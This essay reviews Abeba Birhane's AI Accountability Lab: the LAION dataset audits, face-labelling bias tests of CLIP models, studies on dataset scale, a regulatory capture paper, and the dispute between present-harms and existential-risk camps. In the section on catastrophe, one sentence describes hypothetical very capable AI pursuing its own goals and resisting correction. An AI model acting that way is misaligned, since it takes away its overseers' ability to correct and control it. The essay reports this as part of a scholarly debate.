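In the later paper *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) treat the lower cut-off as a fault in itself. They quote LAION's explanation for its original cut-off of 0.30. LAION's members had tried several values, asked people to judge how well the captions fitted, and found that 0.28 or 0.29 "also seemed okay in many cases", but chose 0.30 to be conservative. Birhane and her co-authors suspect that LAION later lowered the cut-off to get past five billion pairs.

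If the auditors are right, the pursuit of size lowered quality in this case. But their criticism would be of how LAION reached its target, and it might not apply to a builder who kept the old cut-off. A partial check would be fairly easy, because LAION's files include the CLIP score of every pair. Anyone with a copy could repeat the count using only the LAION-2B-en pairs that score 0.30 or more. The auditors do not report doing this.

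The choice of classifier raises a separate doubt. The auditors' published examples include a political headline about spending on "illegal immigrants", which scored 0.90 for hatefulness, and pornographic captions about bondage, which scored even higher. A joke on a T-shirt scored 0.56 for being targeted. The rise might therefore partly reflect more pornography or more partisan news. The auditors report no hand-checked error rate for the classifier on alt text and no check on the language of the captions. They acknowledge that they know of no research on how it performs on different varieties of English, and they ask others to repeat the work with other classifiers.

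These errors would not necessarily invalidate the comparison, since the same classifier scored both datasets. They would create a false rise only if LAION-2B-en contained a larger share of the captions that pysentimiento misclassifies.

### Word matching in the 2021 audit

A more basic problem with the 2021 audit is that its counts of suspected pornography relied on searching captions and web addresses for terms such as "hot". The auditors describe the method as simple string matching and don't mention limiting it to whole words. A plain string match for "hot" would also find "photo", "hotel" and "screenshot", and "photo" is common in image addresses.

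The auditors do not seem to have matched every word this way. They found only 34,516 captions with "Desi" among 414 million. A plain match would also have picked up "design", which must appear in far more captions than that, so they almost certainly searched for "Desi" as a whole word. They may have treated the explicit terms differently, because words in web addresses often run together. Some inflation is likely, but its size is unknown. The paper includes no baseline, such as the same count for a neutral word like "chair".

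LAION labelled each of these pairs "NSFW", "unsure" or "unlikely". Besides the few suspect "Latina" pairs it marked as NSFW, it marked another 5,724 as unsure. Keeping only the "unlikely" pairs would have removed 62% of the suspect "Latina" pairs but only 21% of the "Desi" ones. Either the label failed badly on pictures of South Asian women or many of the "Desi" matches were innocent. The percentages in the 2021 audit are therefore weak evidence, although the auditors did see the pornographic images that their searches returned.

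### Testing models on faces

Hateful captions matter most if models learn from them. The 2023 preprint compared large CLIP-type models trained on the two LAION datasets and found that the one trained on more data classified images of Black men as criminals far more often. The 2024 paper extended the test to 14 models and found less consistent results.

The researchers used photographs of 597 people from the Chicago Face Database, all with neutral expressions and the same grey T-shirt. They used each model to match each face to the best-fitting of eight descriptions: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal or suspicious person. Only three of the model designs had versions trained on each dataset, and only one of those designs was large. The table gives the percentage of men that each design labelled "criminal", first when trained on LAION-400M and then on LAION-2B-en.

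| Model design | Black men | Latino men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 (smaller) | 89% → 49% | 84% → 38% | 63% → 27% |
| ViT-B-32 (smaller) | 99% → 80% | 98% → 51% | 89% → 33% |
| ViT-L-14 (larger) | 12% → 77% | 2% → 71% | 8% → 61% |

The widely quoted increases of 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men are the percentage-point changes in the bottom row. In the two smaller designs the label became less common, which contradicts the Mozilla Foundation's (2024) announcement that the larger the dataset, the more likely a model is to classify people of colour as criminals.

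Even in the large design, most of the change for men was from one insult to another. "Criminal" rose for Black and Latino men as "suspicious person" fell by 65 and 75 points respectively, while "human being" rose by 1 and 6 points. The large design became much less likely to choose "human being" for some groups of women, and the biggest fall was 56 points, for White women. Scores for the animal labels were close to zero in every model, although one sentence in the paper states the opposite.

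Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that a different set of labels, a different sentence or a different model could easily reverse such results, and that they could not control the batch size or the number of passes over the data during training. They argue, fairly, that they used the most standard choices available and still found serious bias. Every model in the table classified Black men as criminals more often than White men, regardless of the size of its dataset.

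### What larger comparisons found

Other researchers have since examined the link between data and bias more directly. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic tools to find the people in that dataset's pictures and label about 200 million of them by apparent gender and race. In pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime, men appeared 57% more often than their share of the whole dataset would predict, people perceived as Black 51% more often and people perceived as Middle Eastern 206% more often. People perceived as White appeared 22% less often.

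The team also measured how much of this passes into models. For each of about 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", they measured how often the matching pictures showed women and how strongly a model associated the word with women. A straight-line fit between the two accounted for 60–70% of the variation in gender bias across words, both in CLIP models and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the pictures showed people who were not White. The gender results are good evidence for Birhane's premise that models absorb what is in their data, but they don't show whether larger datasets are worse, because the team annotated only one dataset.

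Studies that compare many datasets disagree about size:

| Study | What it measured | Larger datasets went with |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues, 2024 | Judgements of people from their faces | Biases structured more like people's own |
| Ghate and colleagues, 2025 | Pleasant and unpleasant associations | No significant change |
| Sarridis and colleagues, 2026 | Resistance to misleading cues | Better results |

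*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to Birhane's view, since it suggests that models trained on more data reproduce human prejudice more faithfully.

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They tested whether each model associated words or pictures for one group more closely with pleasant things than those for another group. The choice of dataset predicted the result better than anything else about the model, while the size of the dataset had no significant effect. Models trained on datasets filtered to improve accuracy tended to show more bias. However, some of the tests compared flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons,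 where bias is harmless.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, published by Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos in July 2026, compared 194 models. It measured how models handle misleading correlations, not hate. In one test, models had to recognise blond hair, which usually belongs to women in the test's photographs. In the other, they had to tell city cars from country cars when the background and a nearby object might suggest the wrong answer. Each model's score was its accuracy on the group it handled worst. Models trained on larger datasets tended to score higher on both tests, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.41. Model size made no significant difference on the car test.

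The same researchers credit curation with gains of up to 25 percentage points. That is the gap between models trained on a carefully filtered dataset of about two billion pairs, which averaged 79% on the car test, and models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size, which averaged 54%. The models also differed in design. Models trained on other curated datasets scored much lower. One dataset averaged 63%, barely above LAION-2B-en's 62%, and another averaged 50%.

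Ghate and colleagues measured something different, so these findings on curation do not necessarily contradict theirs. Both teams studied filters that mostly select pairs for quality or accuracy. Neither tested whether removing hateful and degrading material, as Birhane wants builders to do, would make models fairer. Together, though, the studies make it hard to believe that dataset size alone either causes the problem or will fix it.

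### Whether audits reward secrecy

Auditors can count captions only in datasets that builders publish, but audits might discourage builders from publishing them. A company that saw the criticism of LAION, and later the withdrawal of LAION-5B, could reasonably conclude that keeping its own datasets secret was safer.

Birhane replies that she has always defended open access. In 2021, she and her co-authors praised LAION for "providing a window into this world" and urged it to keep the dataset available to researchers. They expected private datasets to have the same faults, and wanted independent auditors to inspect them and publish the results. In 2023, Birhane and colleagues again wrote that no one can audit a dataset without access to it.

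This answers any charge that she is hostile to open data, but it doesn't remove the incentive to keep data secret, because builders who publish their datasets still receive most of the criticism. Testing models can extend the scrutiny a little to those who don't. The 2023 preprint included OpenAI's own CLIP, whose training data is secret. CLIP chose "human being" for 13.4% of the faces, compared with 18.6% for the model trained on LAION-400M and 9.4% for the one trained on LAION-2B-en. It therefore did worse than the model trained on LAION-400M, an open dataset of about the same size as its own. But the researchers could run the test only because OpenAI had released the model, and they could not trace the result to anything in the data. A law requiring everyone to disclose their training data would do more to remove the advantage of secrecy.

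### The experiment that would settle the question

To isolate the effect of dataset size, researchers would need to keep the crawl and filter the same and vary only the number of image-text pairs. They would need different versions of this experiment to test the claim about captions and the claim about models.

Random samples of different sizes from the same filtered crawl would all have the same share of hateful captions, apart from chance, so comparing them would be pointless. If larger datasets have a higher rate, it must be because builders draw on worse parts of the web or relax their standards as they grow. Researchers would therefore have to expand a crawl in stages, as builders do, keep the CLIP cut-off at 0.30 throughout, and compare the captions added at each stage. They should use several classifiers and check a sample by hand.

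Random samples are suitable for testing models because they keep the mix of material constant. Researchers could train the same designs several times on 400 million and on 2 billion pairs, with the same batch size and total number of training examples, then repeat the face test with many different wordings. If models trained on the larger set consistently produced more "criminal" labels, Birhane would be right that size does harm even when the mix stays the same. Otherwise, the problem would be what builders collect.

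The nearest existing material is CommonPool, the unfiltered web data that *DataComp* offers in four sizes. Sarridis and colleagues tested how well models recognise cars against misleading backgrounds. Average accuracy for the group that models handled worst rose from 21% with 13 million image-text pairs to 62% with a billion, then levelled off at 61% with 12.8 billion. However, the models differed as well as the amount of data, and this test is a poor substitute for testing whether models label people as criminals.

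## Objections from AI safety and industry to the lab's priorities

Birhane wants researchers and regulators to deal with the harm AI already does, above all to marginalised people, before they speculate about superintelligence (AI that would far outperform humans at almost everything). AI safety researchers reply that society can do both. The limited evidence available favours them, since concern about catastrophe has not visibly reduced attention to present harms. Birhane also supported a public letter that dismissed the idea that AI was close to human reasoning, but AI's results in mathematics since then count against the letter's position.

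Industry's main objection is that regulation slows innovation. Birhane's lab lists this among the arguments companies use to justify regulatory capture, the shaping of rules or regulators to favour the industry they are meant to govern.

### Birhane's case

Birhane set out much of her position in an interview with Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*. She said that data centres use large amounts of energy and water, and that companies train models on material whose authors never consented. Companies also pay gig workers very little to label data and screen disturbing content, she said. For these reasons, she finds it "really difficult to see how generative AI can be a net positive". She also argued that a toaster must pass safety tests before it is sold, while AI, which affects society far more, faces few rules and almost no enforcement.

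She also objects to the purposes AI serves in public life, such as predicting which prisoners will reoffend and catching welfare fraud. She would rather see tools that help released prisoners resettle or that find wealthy tax evaders, but thinks nobody builds them because they would make no money or would threaten powerful people. She says "larger, bigger scale general AI has to go", though she thinks small models built for a particular purpose and run by small communities might do some good.

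Much of this case does not depend on a forecast, because the harm has already happened. The people affected can describe it, and a regulator could act on it now. The judgement about net benefit is less secure because it needs an estimate of the benefits as well as the harms, and Birhane did not give one in the interview.

Birhane objects that governments take their view of superintelligence from the people selling AI. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) accuse the European Commission of relying on the opinions of American technology executives. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch goes further in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. It notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated a warning about existential risk in September 2023, praised the companies' voluntary rules seconds later, and within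 months was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act. This sequence suggests a connection, but it doesn't show that the warning led to her push to weaken the Act.

### The regulatory capture paper

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the lab's most ambitious attempt to document corporate power. Seven experts met weekly for about ten months to discuss news reports on AI regulation. They combined their notes with academic work on industries such as tobacco and oil, and with reports by campaign groups, to draw up a first list of the ways companies influence regulation. They tested the list on 25 news articles, revised it, and applied it to 75 more. The final list has 27 mechanisms.

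| Group | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying; private meetings |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials moving to companies, or the reverse |
| Market influence | 4 | A dominant company dictating standards |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Ignoring or misreading laws; retaliating against whistleblowers |
| Influence on knowledge and debate | 10 | Funding research; exaggerating what a technology can do |

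The 75 articles came from Google News searches covering the months around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the AI Act. The searches returned 24,629 results. The researchers kept only Reuters reports, filtered the headlines for relevant words and company names, checked the remaining articles manually, and sampled from the 181 that were left. Two people then read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they saw.

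Birhane and her co-authors found 249 instances in 89 of the 100 articles. The most common groups were influence on knowledge and debate, and elusion of law, mainly competition, privacy, copyright and labour law. About half the articles also contained a justification, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or is red tape (15). They conclude that the industry's power is so corrosive that policymakers "ought to treat it as an emergency".

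The list of mechanisms is a useful guide to what to look for, but the counts are less reliable. The two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles and had none in common in 35, so the final counts depend heavily on the discussions that settled their differences. The counts also depend on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 trial articles, which came from a private forum where researchers shared news, but in 3% of the Reuters articles. Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI’s control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* (2026) describes all 100 articles as published around the summits and negotiations, although the researchers selected only the Reuters articles that way.

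Influence also differs from capture, which, under one definition the researchers cite, occurs when agencies "consistently adopt" the policies that regulated companies favour. News articles can show companies seeking such policies, but showing that they succeeded would require comparing their requests with the resulting rules. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure the extent of capture or its effect on regulation. The call to treat capture as an emergency therefore rests more on their wider reading and values than on the 249 instances.

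Industry can also fairly object that the researchers recorded the claim that regulation stifles innovation as a narrative supporting capture, without assessing whether it was true of the rule in question. A company with a sound complaint about a badly drafted law would look the same in their data as a company making excuses.

Other researchers have raised similar worries about capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* draws on interviews with 17 experts on AI policy, who mainly feared that capture would leave the United States with weak AI regulation or none. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), however, argues that lawmakers who rush to protect the public may expose it to capture instead, because companies know much more about the technology than regulators do.

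### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the fullest reply to what they call the distraction argument. They attribute the argument to several public critics, including the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta. Their reply therefore addresses the present-harms view in general and applies to Birhane only as far as she shares the argument. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI.

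In their reconstruction, critics claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, lets companies steer that debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. For each effect, the authors ask whether it is real, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

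They find little support for the causal claims. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for why investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. Technology executives are prominent because they are rich and powerful, as tobacco and energy executives were when they played down the risks of their own products. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

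Swoboda and colleagues also rely on an earlier analysis of the period after spring 2023, when prominent researchers' warnings of extinction were widely reported. Google searches for AI ethics and for organisations working on it mostly held steady or rose. Foundations also kept funding this work. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. In a statistical model of the search data, more interest in extinction was associated with somewhat more interest in the League and somewhat less in copyright. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. These estimates rest on the assumption that no unmeasured factor drove both kinds of search, which the analyst did not believe.

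Evidence of this kind can rule out a collapse in attention to present harms, but it can't show how much attention those harms would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction. Searches and grants are also poor measures of how legislators spend their time. Competition for attention can be obvious at a single event. Before Britain's AI summit in 2023, the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, noted that the agenda centred on safety rather than privacy, labour or human rights. Swoboda and colleagues answer that an international meeting naturally takes up global risks, just as a climate summit puts warming ahead of local air pollution. That explains the choice, but the time still went to global risks rather than present harms.

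They concede that some trade-offs may be real, and give an example close to Birhane's own work. People worried about present harms might want developers to remove bias and toxicity from datasets, while people worried about extinction might think this does nothing to reduce that risk. Funding for dataset audits could fall even if overall concern about AI harms grew.

The capture paper contains evidence on this dispute but doesn't discuss its relevance. It sorts the justifications found in the articles it analyzes into 11 types, and none is about extinction or superintelligence, even though the search covered the months around the British summit. Companies and their allies relied on older themes such as red tape, competitiveness and the national interest. Some talk of superintelligence may have been counted under "hyping technologies" or the "AI race". Still, if fear of extinction were the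 industry's main tool for avoiding regulation, it should have been easier to find.

Not all the warnings serve the companies' interests. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Companies hoping to build superintelligence would lose a great deal from such a ban. Executives can exploit a fear that other people hold sincerely, but this doesn't affect whether the fear is justified.

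AI safety researchers argue that preventing extinction should take priority because it can't be undone, whereas a government can compensate people whom a welfare algorithm wrongly accused. Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes to catastrophe. The first doesn't require superintelligence, because people could misuse ordinary AI to make weapons. They cite researchers who used a drug-design system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. The second, in which very capable AI pursues its own goals and resists correction, depends much more on how far the technology advances.

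### What language models are and what they can do

Birhane's best-known philosophical claim about language models is that they don't use language as people do. In *Large Models of What?* (2024), she and the psychologist Marek McGann argued that human language involves having a body, taking part in exchanges with others, and having something at stake. Language models lack all three, so Birhane and McGann don't consider them linguistic agents in the human sense. Test results can't settle whether this view is right, because a system could answer every question correctly and still lack a body or anything to lose. Whether language requires those things is a question for philosophy and cognitive science.

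Tests do show whether AI can solve hard problems, but that is a different question. In a May 2025 speech, von der Leyen said people had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but she now expected it "already next year". That November, 73 scientists sent a letter asking her to withdraw the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). Birhane's documented involvement began a week later, when the article she wrote with Kris Shrishak, one of the signatories, backed the letter and called the claims unscientific. By then the letter had more than 200 signatures.

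The signatories call von der Leyen's statement "unscientific and inaccurate" in the letter's opening, which is reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). The Commission had told them that the statement relied on remarks by the heads of Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI, which they described as marketing. They also said that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning (CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*). The Commission's reply was much milder than von der Leyen's statement. The Commission said that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, but that it was not predicting human-level AI within a year (RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*).

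In November 2026, the "next year" of von der Leyen's forecast, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed it with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If "human reasoning" includes solving hard mathematical problems, von der Leyen's forecast was too cautious, and the scientists were wrong to call it inaccurate.

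They had a stronger case for calling it unscientific. The Commission should not have based a forecast on the word of three executives with products to sell, however well the forecast turned out. But Birhane and the signatories also treated the executives' financial interest as a reason to discount their claims about performance, and a government that followed this advice would have been badly prepared for 2026.

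The present-harms view can still hold despite this mistake. A more capable system may do more harm in a welfare office or a police force, so better AI makes the lab's work on deployed systems more urgent. But the contrast between real and speculative harms is now harder to maintain. AI safety researchers have long said that the danger grows with capability, and capability has grown much faster than the letter's signatories thought plausible, though the proof doesn't show that AI will escape human control.

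### The charge of advocacy

A sceptic could say that the AI Accountability Lab has decided its conclusions in advance, because its stated aim is to "dismantle harmful technologies". The objection is based on the lab's own wording, so it deserves an answer no matter who raises it.

One answer is that company-funded researchers have commitments too, with more money behind them. Birhane and her co-authors describe academics who draw company salaries while publishing under their university's name, and companies that publish only some of their internal research. Large technology companies also sponsor the main conferences on the harms of algorithms, including FAccT, which gave Birhane a prize in 2022 and published the capture paper in 2026. The FAccT example also weakens this answer, since the sponsorship evidently did not stop the conference from accepting a paper that attacks its sponsors.

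Bias on one side doesn't cancel bias on the other, so a reader still needs to know whether a study could have produced a result its authors did not want. The lab's researchers do reasonably well on this in their dataset work. Their face tests, for example, included the two smaller designs that went against their argument about scale. The capture paper has weaker protection against bias. The people classifying articles could mark one as showing no capture, but the scheme gave them no way to record that a company's objection was reasonable.

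### The AI for Good keynote

The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, invited Birhane to give a keynote at its AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2025. By her account, in Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, she sent the organisers an abstract more than a month before the talk and her slides a week before. Two hours before the talk, they told her to cut some slides or replace the keynote with an onstage conversation without slides.

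Birhane removed references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel and changed "genocide" to "war crimes". She also dropped a slide about what she called illegal data torrenting by Meta. The last disputed slide carried the words "No AI for War Crimes" and the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. She told Goudarzi that the organisers wanted her to remove it or add hundreds of other logos, so that it would not single out those companies. When she refused, they said she could not speak, but they relented about ten minutes later and she showed the slide.

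The ITU said that all speakers were welcome to share their personal views on technology's role in society, and did not deny demanding the cuts, according to Coda Story. Birhane's account is therefore uncontested on the main point, but the reason for the demand remains unclear. She believes the ITU was protecting big technology companies. This fits the ITU's announcement that Microsoft was the summit's top sponsor and Cisco a session partner. But the sponsor list doesn't include Amazon, Google or Palantir, and a UN agency might have diplomatic reasons for avoiding the word "genocide".

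Birhane also counted 82 speakers on the main stage, of whom 37 came from industry, five from universities and three from civil society. The count supports her complaint about whose views the summit promoted. The dispute is weaker evidence on whether her charges against the companies were correct, because the ITU's statement did not address them. She later gave the full talk at Mozilla's festival, according to the podcast Computer Says Maybe.

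### Common ground

Both camps distrust self-regulation. Birhane and her co-authors list it among the narratives that support capture, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives who lobby for self-regulation could draw attention away from present harms. They add that concern about extinction strengthens the case for regulating AI now. According to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists who warn of catastrophe, signed a letter urging the Commission to use all its enforcement powers over the riskiest general-purpose models. Birhane's lab is pressing the Commission to enforce the same law's rules on training data.

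Some campaigners against AI's present harms also take its long-term dangers seriously. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for AlgorithmWatch, say they do, but they object to the outsized attention superintelligence gets when existing models already need governing.

The two camps could also work together on independent audits, which Birhane and her co-authors recommend as a defence against capture. An inspector with legal access to a company's models and training data could check the captions for slurs and test whether the models help people make weapons. The two inspections would need different specialists, and a regulator would still have to decide how much to spend on each.
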